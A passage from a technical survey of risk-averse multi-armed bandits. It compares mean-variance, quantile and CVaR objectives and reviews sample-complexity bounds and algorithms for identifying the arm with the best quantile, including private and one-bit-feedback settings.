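For normal arms, CVaR is linear in μ and σ, like the quantile, but puts a larger penalty on σ at the same level. At τ = 0.1 it equals μ − 1.755σ, which ranks arms in the same order as the quantile at a level of about 0.04. Choosing between CVaR and a quantile for normal arms is therefore equivalent to choosing a level.

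The shape of the curves also determines how a change of units affects the ranking. Suppose the learner doubles every reward, so that C has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 while D has mean 14 and standard deviation 6. The quantile ranking still changes at z = −1. But with λ = 0.2, C scores 9.2 and D scores 6.8, which reverses their order in the table. A learner who changes the units must therefore adjust λ to preserve the ranking, but can keep the same τ.

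### How mean-variance can reject a better arm

Consider an arm that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another that always pays 0. The first arm can never do worse than the second and does better half of the time. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so at λ = 0.3 its score is

5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5.

The arm that always pays 0 has a score of 0, and mean-variance ranks it first.

Variance counts a reward far above the mean as a risk, just like a reward equally far below it. If the prize is x instead of 10, the score is x/2 − 0.3x²/4. The score rises until the prize reaches 3.33, then falls, and is negative for any prize above 6.67. A learner with this objective would therefore choose an arm with a prize of 3.33 over an otherwise identical arm with a prize of 10.

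A short calculation locates the trouble. Suppose an arm pays x with probability p, and x rises by a small amount ε. The mean rises by pε, and the variance changes by about 2p(x − μ)ε. The score therefore changes by about

pε × (1 − 2λ(x − μ)),

which is negative if x is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. At λ = 0.3 that limit is 1.67, and the prize of 10 is 5 above the mean. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, recount the corresponding theorem by Maccheroni and co-authors. Mean-variance respects dominance among prospects that never exceed their means by more than this limit. For any prospect beyond the limit, an arbitrarily small improvement exists that lowers its score.

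Other formulas that combine mean and variance share this fault. In 1969 the insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that no sensible person could be indifferent between two combinations of mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate the argument with two lottery tickets. The first pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, for a mean of 10 and a variance of 225. The second pays 45 or −5 with equal probability, for a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. At λ = 0.025 both score 4.375, and any larger λ favours the first ticket, which is plainly worse. Borch showed how to build such a pair from any two combinations with different means and different variances.

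Borch concluded that indifference curves for mean and variance cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far. The tickets show only that a person cannot be indifferent between every pair of prospects with those means and variances, and restricting the prospects can remove the contradiction. Mean-variance respects dominance when arms are normal, because one normal arm dominates another only when their variances are equal, and mean-variance then ranks them by mean. It also respects dominance when rewards are bounded and λ is small enough. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, none can be more than 1 above its mean, so any λ up to 0.5 works.

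Another remedy, which Johnstone and Lindley trace to Hanoch, Levy and Sarnat, is to discard dominated prospects and then apply mean-variance to the rest. This is easy for an investor who knows the distributions, but a bandit learner would have to compare whole CDFs from samples, which loses much of the simplicity that makes mean-variance attractive.

Maccheroni and co-authors instead changed the objective, in effect capping high rewards before computing the score. For the arm that pays 0 or 10, the cap at λ = 0.3 is 3.33 and the score becomes 0.83, so the arm ranks above one that always pays 0. But the cap creates ties. In an example that Wang and colleagues discuss, one prospect pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. Ordinary mean-variance at λ = 1 gives the first a higher score, 1.25 against 0.56. The capped version cuts both off at 2.5, so their scores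 are equal. Wang and colleagues remove the tie by giving every outcome at least a small positive weight, which the decision-maker chooses in advance.

A quantile objective never ranks a dominated arm above the arm that dominates it, but it can also tie them. At τ = 0.1, for example, the arm that pays 0 or 10 and the arm that always pays 0 both have a quantile of 0.

### The case for variance

Mean-variance depends on every outcome, including those below the chosen quantile. When arm B's worst reward changes from −10 to −1000, its score at λ = 0.1 falls from 3.60 to about −3916. Mean-variance also ranks the loans sensibly. The pair of independent loans has the same mean as the loan of double size but half the variance (768 versus 1536), so the pair scores higher for every λ above 0.

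The objection that variance penalizes high rewards is weaker when rewards are roughly symmetric. In a symmetric distribution, half of the variance comes from rewards below the mean, so penalizing all of the variance is equivalent to penalizing only that half at twice the rate. A variance penalty can still violate dominance when rewards are symmetric. This happens with the arm that returns 0 or 10 because λ is too large for the scale of the rewards.

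*Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) describes mean-variance as a relaxed form of the problem of maximizing the mean for a given variance. The parameter λ can be read as the amount of mean reward the decision-maker will give up to reduce the variance by one unit.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) offers a more surprising defence of mean-variance preferences, based on the other risks people face when they choose between prospects. If one prospect has a higher mean than another, adding some independent background noise to both makes the higher-mean prospect dominate. Every quantile would then rank the two in the same order as the mean. If the means are equal, adding a suitable noise makes the prospect with the lower variance second-order dominate the other. The paper derives axioms for mean-variance preferences from these results.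 The results give weaker support for using mean-variance in a particular problem, because the noise has to be of the right kind and a decision-maker's actual background risks may not be.

Mean-variance is also easy to estimate. The learner needs only the average and the variance of the rewards seen so far. For rewards between 0 and 1, Sani and colleagues give an error bound which, for n pulls and in the notation used here, is

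(1 + 5λ) × √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

and the chance of a larger error shrinks in proportion to δ. The bound does not depend on the shape of the distribution within that range, whereas a quantile is hard to estimate where the CDF is nearly flat. Without a limit on the rewards, the learner needs some other assurance about the tails, because squaring the rewards magnifies the effect of rare extremes. Hu, Charpentier and colleagues (2022), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting*, assume tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, with a known bound on their width.

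### Heavy tails and missing moments

Some objectives have no finite value when the reward distribution has heavy enough tails. Mean-variance requires a finite mean and variance. CVaR averages only over the lower tail, so Cassel and colleagues require only that this tail have a finite average. A quantile exists for every distribution, as *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022) notes in comparing it with CVaR.

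The objectives disagree about such arms in a test problem from Kagrecha and colleagues, where losses follow Lomax distributions, whose tails shrink like a power of the loss. One arm has a tail exponent of 2.75, an average loss of about 0.40 and an average loss of 2.55 in the worst 5% of cases. The competing arms have an exponent of 2 and an average loss of 3 in the worst 5% of cases, which implies an overall average of about 0.38. Written as rewards, the means are about −0.40 for the first arm and −0.38 for the competitors, and the 0.05-quantiles are about −1.37 and −1.31. The competitors are therefore slightly better by mean and by quantile, but worse by CVaR, because their extra risk lies beyond the quantile. Their variance is infinite, so mean-variance ranks them below the first arm for any λ above 0.

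| | Mean | Mean-variance | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for dominance | Always ranks the dominating arm higher | Can rank the dominated arm higher | Never ranks the dominated arm higher, but may tie | Never ranks the dominated arm higher, but may tie |
| Sensitivity to the size of disasters | In proportion to size and probability | Grows with the square of the size | None below the quantile | In proportion to size, within the worst fraction τ |
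| Treatment of upside | Counts it in full | Penalises increases in rewards more than 1/(2λ) above the mean | Ignores the size of rewards above the quantile | Ignores the size of rewards above the τ-quantile |
| Dependence on units | Same ranking after a change of unit or zero point | λ must change with the unit | Needs only the order of outcomes | Same ranking after a change of unit or zero point |
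| Moments needed for a finite value | First | First and second | None | Finite average in the lower tail |

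## How many samples does it take to find the arm with the best quantile?

In the fixed-confidence setting, a learner may take as many samples as it needs, but it must identify the arm with the highest τ-quantile with probability at least 1 − δ. It therefore needs a range for each arm that almost certainly contains that arm's quantile, and a rule for deciding when two ranges are enough to tell which arm's quantile is higher.

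Counting rewards gives a range that is likely to contain an arm's τ-quantile, Q(τ), without any assumption about the tails of the reward distribution. If the arm's CDF is continuous, each pull gives a reward at or below Q(τ) with probability exactly τ, so the number of such rewards in n pulls behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability τ. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads almost certainly lies between 400 and 600, so the median of an arm pulled 1,000 times almost certainly lies between its 400th and 600th smallest rewards.

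### Successive elimination

Nikolakakis and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that samples all remaining arms equally often and drops arms as they fall behind. For K arms, the half-width of the range, measured in levels, is

D(n) = √(log(4Kn²/δ) / (2n)).

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Find the smallest n above 1 for which D(n) is at most both τ and 1 − τ, and pull every arm n times.
2. Pull each remaining arm once more, increase n by one and recompute D(n).
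3. Sort each remaining arm's n rewards from lowest to highest. The reward at position n(τ − D(n)), rounded down, is the arm's lower bound. The reward at position n(τ + D(n)), rounded up, is its upper bound.
4. Drop every arm whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound of some other remaining arm.
5. Return to step 2 until only one arm remains, and name that arm.

The wait in step 1 is necessary because, with fewer pulls, one of the two positions would be outside the sorted list. With K = 10 and δ = 0.05, D(1,000) is about 0.101, so after 1,000 pulls of each arm, the bounds for the median are the 398th and 602nd smallest rewards. The algorithm eliminates an arm if another arm's 398th smallest reward is at least as high as its 602nd.

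The formula for D(n) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the proportion of heads in n tosses differs from the coin's bias by more than D with probability at most 2e^(−2nD²). Substituting D(n) for D makes this bound δ/(2Kn²). The bounds sum to less than δ over all K arms and every n, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every range contains the true quantile at every step. Then the algorithm never drops the best arm, because the best arm's upper bound is at least its own quantile and every other arm's lower bound is below that quantile.

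The n² in the formula allows for checking after every pull. At n = 10,000 the logarithm is 25.1, and n² accounts for 18.4 of it.

### The level gap

When arms are compared by their means, the difficulty depends on the difference between the means. The obvious counterpart for quantiles is the value gap, the difference between the two quantiles in units of reward. Nikolakakis and colleagues show that this is the wrong measure and use a gap in probability levels instead. If Q_i is the quantile function of a suboptimal arm i, and Q* is that of the best arm, the level gap is

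Δ_i = the supremum of all η ≥ 0 for which Q_i(τ + η) ≤ Q*(τ − η).

The gap is the largest amount by which we can both raise the quantile level for the worse arm and lower it for the better arm before the worse arm's quantile overtakes the better arm's.

Arm A from the earlier example gives a reward of 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and arm B gives −10, 2 or 6 with probabilities 0.04, 0.16 and 0.8. At τ = 0.1, A is better because its quantile is 3 and B's is 2. B's quantile stays at 2 up to level 0.2, and A's stays at 3 at every level down to 0, so the level gap is 0.1. At τ = 0.19, both quantiles are unchanged, but B's rises to 6 above level 0.2, so the level gap is only 0.01.

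| τ | Better arm | Value gap | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.19 | A | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 0.21 | B | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | B | 2 | 0.3 |

The value gap can also change a lot without affecting the difficulty. If every reward x becomes e^x, normal arms become log-normal arms, and the distances between their quantiles can become much larger. The order of the rewards stays the same, so the level gaps don't change. In simulations by Nikolakakis and colleagues, the algorithm needed the same number of pulls for both kinds of arm.

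If the CDFs are strictly increasing and their slope never exceeds L, the level gap is at most L/2 times the value gap, so two quantiles that are close in value are hard to tell apart.

### When no number of samples is enough

At τ = 0.2, the level gap between A and B is zero. A is the right answer, but moving a tiny amount of probability in B from 2 to 6 would raise B's 0.2-quantile to 6 and make B the right answer. The shift can be arbitrarily small, so no finite number of pulls can rule it out.

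Nikolakakis and colleagues prove this in general. They calculate how much probability would have to move within each of the two distributions to reverse the order of their quantiles. If the level gap is less than both τ/2 and (1 − τ)/2, this amount equals the level gap. If the gap is zero, an arbitrarily small change can reverse the order, so no algorithm can reliably identify the better arm.

A tie does not cause this difficulty. Suppose one arm always pays 2 and another pays 1 or 2 with equal probability. The second arm's median is 1, but a tiny change in its probabilities would raise it to 2. The first arm would still be a correct answer, since the medians would then be equal. The level gap is defined with "≤" to allow for this, so it is 0.5 here. With a strict inequality, the gap would be zero, which would wrongly imply that this easy problem is impossible.

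### Upper and lower bounds

The level gap determines when the algorithm drops an arm. If all the ranges are correct, an arm's upper bound is at most its true quantile at level τ + 2D(n) + 1/n, and the best arm's lower bound is at least its true quantile at level τ − 2D(n) − 1/n. In each case, one D(n) comes from the chosen position in the list and the other from sampling error. The algorithm therefore drops arm i by the time 2D(n) + 1/n is at most Δ_i.

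For A and B alone, with δ = 0.05, this happens after about 4,400 pulls of each arm at τ = 0.1 and about 636,000 at τ = 0.19. The gap is ten times smaller, so the learner needs about a hundred times as many pulls, plus some for the logarithm. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of pulls is at most a constant times

the sum over suboptimal arms of (log(K/δ) + log(1/Δ_i)) / Δ_i².

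In the simulations, the average number of pulls was about 1.5 times this expression. The bound does not cover the unlucky runs, some of which may never end. If the algorithm wrongly drops the best arm and two of the remaining arms are identical, it will keep sampling them forever.

For the lower bound, Nikolakakis and colleagues construct a set of arms that is hard for every algorithm. Each arm pays 0 with some probability and otherwise a random amount between 0 and 1. The probability of 0 is 1/3 − γ for the best arm and 1/3 for the others. Before stopping, the learner has to rule out that one of the others really has a probability of 1/3 − 2γ, which would make it the best. The KL divergence between those two possibilities is at most 12γ², and γ is proportional to the level gap. An algorithm that is right with probability at least 1 − δ on every solvable problem therefore needs, on average,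 at least

the sum over suboptimal arms of 3(1 − τ)² / (100Δ_i²) × log(1/(4δ))

pulls on these arms.

In both bounds, the number of pulls grows as 1/Δ_i², but the constants are far apart. With ten arms, τ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and all gaps equal to 0.1, the lower bound is 11 pulls in total, while the upper bound is about 4,700 pulls per arm. The construction behind the lower bound is also of little use when τ is well below 1/3, because all its arms then have a quantile of 0. The lower bound applies to one hard problem and doesn't give the number of pulls needed for any given set of arms. For VaR, Agrawal and colleagues provide a lower bound that does, and an algorithm that attains it as δ tends to 0.

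### What other algorithms improved

Szörényi and colleagues gave the first fixed-confidence method with few assumptions, an algorithm called QPAC. They point out that Yu and Nikolova's earlier method assumed densities bounded away from zero and had to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round. QPAC also works by elimination, but it uses a bound on the error of the whole estimated CDF. The number of samples it needs does not depend on how many different rewards there are.

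QPAC avoids the impossible cases by accepting a small error in the quantile level. An arm counts as good enough if its (τ + ε)-quantile is at least the highest τ-quantile among the arms. At τ = 0.2 with ε = 0.05, both A and B pass, so the learner can stop and name either. The number of pulls then depends on 1/max(ε, gap)² instead of 1/gap². However, the learner doesn't know the gap when it chooses ε. At τ = 0.1, ε = 0.15 would let it choose B, since B's 0.25-quantile is 6, even though B has the worse 0.1-quantile.

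The bounds for QPAC treat all levels alike, although a biased coin gives less variable counts than a fair one. The variance of a single toss is τ(1 − τ), which is 0.25 at the median and 0.0475 at τ = 0.05. David and Shimkin, in *Pure Exploration for Max-Quantile Bandits*, brought this factor into the theory. For their lower bound, they suppose that the learner already knows the best quantile, which reduces the task to the ordinary bandit problem with rewards of 0 and 1 mentioned earlier. The known lower bound for that problem gives

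τ(1 − τ) / (2 max(ε, gap)²) × log(1/(2.4δ))

pulls for each suboptimal arm. The gap here is slightly different, as it measures how far the worse arm's CDF exceeds τ just below the best quantile.

Their algorithm, Max-Q, repeatedly samples the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its quantile and stops when that arm has enough samples. A second version doubles the chosen arm's number of samples each time, which reduces a logarithm in the bound to a logarithm of a logarithm. The upper bounds contain the factor 1 − τ rather than τ(1 − τ). They match the lower bound when τ is at least 0.5, but the factor saves almost no samples at the low levels a cautious learner would use. The experiments cover only high levels. With ten uniformly distributed arms, ε = 0.005 and τ = 0.99, QPAC needed about 19 million pulls on average, and the doubling version of Max-Q needed about 260,000.

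Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, obtained the saving at both ends of the distribution. They replaced D(n) with

1.5√(τ(1 − τ)ℓ(n)) + 0.8ℓ(n), where ℓ(n) = (1.4 log log(2.1n) + log(5K/δ)) / n.

These bounds also hold at all times at once, and the correction for repeated checking grows only as log log n. The proof divides time into blocks of increasing length and controls the error in each block rather than at each pull. With ten arms, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the half-width is about 0.025 at the median and 0.011 at τ = 0.05, compared with 0.035 for D(n) at every level. No method that bounds a quantile at all times can do much better, because the half-width cannot shrink faster than √(2τ(1 − τ) log log n / n).

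Howard and Ramdas also changed the sampling rule. In each round, their algorithm, QLUCB, samples the arm with the highest lower bound and, among the other arms, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the first arm's lower bound is at least as high as every other arm's upper bound. This rule avoids sampling arms that clearly aren't the best, and it works with or without a tolerance.

QLUCB needed between 5 and 50 times fewer samples than QPAC and the doubling version of Max-Q in experiments on ten arms, at quantile levels τ from 0.05 to 0.95 and with ε = 0.025. The arms were uniform, normal, or Cauchy, a distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. Most of the improvement came from the tighter bounds rather than the sampling rule. The theoretical bound on QLUCB's total number of pulls is less impressive, since it lacks the factor τ(1 − τ) and exceeds the known lower bounds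 by a factor that includes log K.

### The cost of an extreme level

Extreme quantile levels can require many samples, either because the algorithm uses a loose bound or because the data contain little information about the tail. The elimination algorithm's initial wait is an example of the first cause. With ten arms and δ = 0.05, D(n) falls to 0.5 after 27 pulls per arm, but to 0.05 only after 4,721. At τ = 0.01, the wait is about 153,000 pulls per arm.

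Some of that wait is unavoidable, because a learner cannot put a lower bound on a quantile until it has probably seen a reward below it. At τ = 0.05, the chance of seeing no such reward in n pulls is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below δ/K = 0.005 after 104 pulls. At the median, 8 pulls are enough.

| Pulls per arm before a lower bound is possible | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolakakis and colleagues' D(n) | 27 | 4,721 | 175 |
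| Howard and Ramdas's bound | 45 | 690 | 15 |
| Minimum for a single check | 8 | 104 | 13 |

The wait for D(n) grows roughly as 1/τ², whereas the minimum grows as 1/τ. Most of the 175-fold increase therefore comes from the bound, and a learner can avoid that part by using the bound of Howard and Ramdas instead.

After the wait, the cost depends on how thinly the rewards are spread around the quantile. If the arm has density f at its τ-quantile, the variance of the estimate from n pulls is approximately

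τ(1 − τ) / (nf²).

A low density makes the estimate less precise, because a small error in the level then corresponds to a large error in the reward. The table gives the estimate's variance multiplied by n.

| Distribution | Mean | Median | 0.05-quantile | 0.01-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

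If the arms are normal with equal variances, the mean and every quantile rank them the same way, but comparing the 0.05-quantiles takes about 4.5 times as many samples as comparing the means. For uniform arms, the 0.05-quantile is easier to estimate than the mean, because the density does not fall towards the ends. An extreme quantile therefore takes many samples to estimate only if the density is low in the tail.

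The normal case also shows how many samples a loose bound adds. Take two normal arms with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by a small amount d. Their quantiles differ by d at every level, but the level gap is about fd/2. From the median to τ = 0.05, f drops from 0.399 to 0.103, so 1/gap² rises 15-fold. Over the same range τ(1 − τ) falls by a factor of 5.3, so the number of samples required rises only 2.8-fold, as τ(1 − τ)/f² goes from 1.57 to 4.5. An algorithm that ignores the factor τ(1 − τ) needs 15 times as many samples at τ = 0.05 as at the median.

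The level gap also cannot exceed τ, however different the arms are. In the earlier example of two normal arms, C has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and D has mean 7 and standard deviation 3. At τ = 0.1, C's quantile is higher by 0.56 and the level gap is 0.026. At τ = 0.01, C's quantile is higher by 2.65, but the level gap is just under 0.01. Moving from τ = 0.1 to τ = 0.01 therefore makes the difference in value almost five times as large, but the elimination algorithm's guarantee requires more than six times as many pulls.

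### One-bit answers

Sometimes the learner can't observe the exact rewards. For example, a low-power sensor might be able to send only one bit per measurement. Lau and Scarlett study a learner that chooses a threshold before each pull and observes only whether the reward was at or below it.

This is enough to find a quantile, because the answer at any threshold x is "yes" with probability F(x), and the τ-quantile is the point where that probability crosses τ. The learner can find this point by binary search, raising the threshold when "yes" is too rare and lowering it when "yes" is too common. Because the answers are random, the search must tolerate errors. In every round, the algorithm runs two such searches for each arm, one for a level just below τ and one for a level just above, to get a lower and an upper bound on the arm's quantile. It then eliminates arms as before and halves the margin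 around τ for the next round.

The algorithm needs to be given a range of length R that contains all the quantiles, although rewards can fall outside it. It accepts an arm whose quantile is within a set tolerance of the best, measured in units of reward. The number of pulls has the usual 1/gap² form, with an extra term that grows as log(R/tolerance). If R is 1,000 and the tolerance is 1, the algorithm searches about 2,000 possible thresholds, which takes 11 steps without noise. If R is a million and the tolerance is still 1, it takes 21.

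For means, the comparable one-bit method has regret that grows in proportion to the range of the rewards. The comparison is only suggestive, because that result concerns regret rather than best-arm identification. Still, quantiles should be easier because they depend only on yes-or-no answers about whether rewards fall below a threshold, whereas a mean depends on the size of every reward.

Lau and Scarlett also prove that the logarithmic term is unavoidable with threshold questions, even for two arms with fixed rewards. Apart from such logarithmic terms, their upper bound matches a lower bound for learners that observe every reward in full, so the restriction increases the number of samples needed only slightly.

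Unlike a tolerance in levels, a tolerance in reward units still leaves some problems that no algorithm can solve. For example, at τ = 0.2, a learner with a reward tolerance of 0.5 still can't safely choose between A and B. Lau and Scarlett show that their version of the level gap is zero in essentially all unsolvable problems and positive in all others.

### Private data

Privacy rules can also limit what the learner sees or reveals. Under differential privacy, the standard definition, changing one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^β. A smaller β means stronger privacy. Algorithms usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise, and they need more noise if one person's data can change the result more.

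Changing one person's reward can change a quantile a lot. The median of the rewards 0, 0, 0, M and M is 0, but changing a single 0 to M makes it M. An algorithm that published a private estimate of the median would therefore need noise on the scale of the range of rewards. Nikolakakis and colleagues avoid this by never publishing a quantile. To compare two arms, their private algorithm starts from the lower bound of one and the upper bound of the other. It then moves down the first arm's sorted list and up the second's, one place at a time, and counts the steps for which the first arm's reward is still at least as high. Changing one reward changes this count by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to protect each person. The algorithm drops the second arm if the noisy count is high enough.

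Up to logarithmic factors, the number of pulls of each suboptimal arm rises from 1/gap² to

1/gap² + K/(β × gap).

The factor of K appears because the algorithm compares every pair of arms, and each arm's privacy budget has to cover all its comparisons. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and the algorithm's constants, the privacy term is larger whenever β is below about 3.6. Private algorithms for finding the arm with the best mean do not have this factor, and Nikolakakis and colleagues leave open whether algorithms for quantiles can avoid it too.

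That scheme trusts the learner with the raw rewards. Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own answer before sending it. Cai, Hu and Wu (2026), in *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy*, combine this with threshold questions. Each person answers truthfully with probability r and otherwise answers according to a coin toss. The learner moves its estimate up or down a little after each answer, and averages the estimates over time. The variance of the result, again multiplied by the number of answers, is approximately

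τ(1 − τ)/f² + (1 − r²)/(4r²f²).

The second term is the variance added by privacy. Unlike the first, it does not contain τ(1 − τ), so privacy increases the variance by a larger factor at extreme levels. With r = 0.5 (a β of about 1.1), the variance is 4 times as large as without privacy at the median, and about 17 times as large at τ = 0.05. For a normal arm with standard deviation 1, the variance at τ = 0.05 rises from 4.5 to about 75.

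The best-arm algorithm of Cai and colleagues uses the same leader-and-challenger rule as QLUCB. Its guarantee is weaker because the probability of a correct answer is sure to reach 1 − δ only in the limit as the initial sample from each arm grows. There is no bound on the number of pulls.

The experiment used one normal arm with standard deviation 2 and three with standard deviation 1, all with mean 0, at levels from 0.3 to 0.7. In 1,000 runs of each setting, the algorithm always stopped within 500,000 pulls and chose an arm within the tolerance. It needed the most pulls near the median, which is the same for all four arms, and generally needed more as r fell. The experiment did not include the extreme levels at which the formula predicts the most pulls.

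In a second test, the algorithm searched American survey data for the education group with the highest median salary, with δ = 0.05. As r fell from 0.9 to 0.75, the number of answers used in a typical run rose from 728 to 1,084, and the share of runs that chose the group with the highest median fell from 90.5% to 84.5%. These shares are below 95%, but some of the other choices may have been acceptable, because the algorithm was allowed to choose any group whose median was within roughly 10% of the highest. However, the initial sample was only 100 answers per group, which is too small for the theory to guarantee 95% accuracy.

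## Why can a quantile be learned from any distribution when the mean and CVaR cannot?

The algorithms of the previous section find the arm with the best quantile without assuming anything about how large or small the rewards can be. No algorithm can do the same for the mean or CVaR, because identifying the best arm with a guaranteed probability of 1 − δ takes an infinite number of pulls on average when the reward distributions are unrestricted. The difference comes from how much each quantity can change when the distribution changes too little to detect.

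### The closest rival

Suppose an arm's rewards come from a distribution P, and the learner has to rule out another distribution Q. For each reward, it can compute the ratio of the likelihood under P to the likelihood under Q, then multiply these ratios together and reject Q if the product ever reaches 1/δ. If the rewards came from Q, this would happen with probability at most δ. Since they come from P, the logarithm of the product grows by KL(P, Q) per pull on average, so the learner needs about log(1/δ) / KL(P, Q) pulls to reject Q.

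A bandit learner has to rule out every distribution that would change its answer, and the closest one takes longest. The quantity that matters is

KL_inf(P, x) = the smallest KL(P, Q) over all allowed distributions Q whose functional value is at least x.

"At least" becomes "at most" when the learner is checking whether an arm might be worse than it looks. The allowed distributions are those that fit the learner's assumptions, for example that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Weaker assumptions allow more distributions, so KL_inf can only decrease or stay the same.

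Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that ruling out any set of rival distributions takes at least log(1/δ) / KL_inf pulls on average, where KL_inf is the smallest KL divergence from the arm's distribution to any rival. For a normal arm with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, the closest normal rival with the same standard deviation and a mean of at most 0 has a KL divergence of 0.005. With δ = 0.05, ruling it out takes at least about 600 pulls on average.

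With several arms, the learner also has to decide how to divide its pulls. The ranking would be wrong if the best arm were really a little worse than it looks and some arm j a little better, so that their values met at a level x. If the best arm gets a share w₁ of the pulls and arm j a share w_j, the evidence against this possibility grows per pull by

w₁ × (KL_inf for lowering the best arm to x) + w_j × (KL_inf for raising arm j to x).

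The hardest case is the arm j and level x that make this sum smallest. Let V be the sum in the hardest case when the learner divides its pulls as well as possible. Agrawal and colleagues show that every algorithm with an error probability of at most δ needs at least log(1/(4δ)) / V pulls on average. If V is zero, the average number of pulls is infinite.

### A jackpot too rare to see

To see why V is zero for the mean, take any arm and mix in a reward of M with a small probability ε. Every other reward becomes less likely by the factor 1 − ε, so if the arm never paid M before, the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is

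−log(1 − ε), which is about ε.

Suppose we alter an arm so that, with a small probability ε, it returns a very large reward M. Its mean rises by about εM. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and M = 10⁸, the mean rises by about 100, yet a learner that pulls the arm a million times has a 37% chance of never receiving that reward.

In the running example, arm A has a mean of 4 and arm B has a mean of 4.72. Before naming B, the learner must rule out such a jackpot in A, which would raise A's mean to about 104. With δ = 0.05, this takes at least 2.1 million pulls of A on average. The learner must also rule out a jackpot of 10¹¹ with probability 10⁻⁹, which takes at least 2.1 billion. Since M has no limit, ε can be arbitrarily small, so no finite average number of pulls is enough.

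Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019) prove in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions* that the expected number of pulls of every suboptimal arm is infinite. This holds even if the learner knows that all the distributions are light-tailed, meaning that extreme rewards become exponentially rare, but has no limit on their scale. Bahadur and Savage (1956) had proved a related result, that there is no useful test of whether a mean is zero if the statistician knows only that the mean is finite.

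When δ is small, the average number of pulls is infinite because most runs never end, not merely because a few are very long. Suppose B is the right answer and an algorithm sometimes names it within n pulls. If A had a jackpot large enough to make A the right answer, but so rare that n pulls would almost certainly miss it, the algorithm would still name B almost as often. B would then be wrong, so the algorithm may name it with probability at most δ. This holds for every n, so the algorithm can name B with probability at most δ on the original problem too. It can also name A, the wrong answer there, with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, an algorithm that kept its promise for every distribution would therefore run forever at least 90% of the time.

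For CVaR, the problem is rare, very low rewards. A reward of −M with small probability ε lowers CVaR(τ) by about εM/τ, while a rare, very high reward has almost no effect because CVaR averages only the worst outcomes. At τ = 0.1, A is the better arm, with a CVaR of 3 against −2.8 for B. The table shows how adding a one-in-a-million chance of an extreme reward affects A.

| Arm A | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | 0.1-quantile |
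|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| With a chance of 10⁸ | about 104 | 3 | 3 |
| With a chance of −10⁸ | about −96 | about −997 | 3 |

The learner can't conclude that A has the better CVaR until it has ruled out disasters of every size, so V is again zero. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that if the distributions are unrestricted, no algorithm can identify the arm with the best CVaR in a finite average number of pulls.

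### Quantiles and coin flips

An arm's τ-quantile is at most x exactly when F(x), the probability of a reward no greater than x, is at least τ. Lowering the quantile to x in a rival distribution therefore requires raising this probability from F(x) to at least τ. How far above or below x the rewards fall doesn't matter.

Suppose the learner records only whether each reward is at most x. Each pull is then a coin flip, and the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q is

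d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence from the arm to any rival is at least the divergence between their coins. Multiplying the arm's probabilities up to x by τ/F(x) and those above x by (1 − τ)/(1 − F(x)) gives a rival that attains this bound. This rescaling leaves the relative frequencies on each side of x unchanged, so the full rewards carry no more information about the difference than the coin flips do.

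For lowering the quantile to x, KL_inf is therefore d(F(x), τ) if F(x) is below τ, and zero otherwise, because the quantile is then already at most x. Raising the quantile works the same way, except that the relevant probability is that of a reward strictly below x, which has to fall to τ. Agrawal and colleagues write the two results as

lowering to x: d(min(F(x), τ), τ)

raising to x: d(max(F(x⁻), τ), τ), where F(x⁻) is the probability of a reward below x.

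These formulas contain only probabilities, so a reward of 10⁸ counts the same as any other reward above x, and changing the probabilities by 10⁻⁶ hardly affects the results.

When F(x) is close to τ, d(F(x), τ) is approximately (F(x) − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ)). This is why the earlier bounds contain the inverse square of the level gap and the factor τ(1 − τ).

For arms A and B at τ = 0.1, the 0.1-quantiles are 3 and 2. A never gives a reward of 2 or less, so lowering its quantile to 2 means raising the probability of such a reward from 0 to 0.1, and KL_inf is d(0, 0.1) = 0.105. B gives a reward below 3 with probability 0.2, so raising its quantile to 3 has a KL_inf of d(0.2, 0.1) = 0.044. The learner has to rule out both changes, and the best way to do this is to give A about 30% of the pulls and B about 70%, which makes V about 0.031. With δ = 0.05, every algorithm needs at least 52 pulls on average.

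### An optimal algorithm for any distribution

The algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues for VaR uses these formulas directly. After each pull, it treats the estimated CDFs as if they were the true ones and works out the best division of pulls between the arms. It then samples so as to keep close to that division, while making sure that it never neglects any arm for long. It stops when the total evidence against the closest rival exceeds

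log((K − 1)/δ) + 8 log(1 + log((K − 1)/δ)) + 6 log(1 + log(t/2)),

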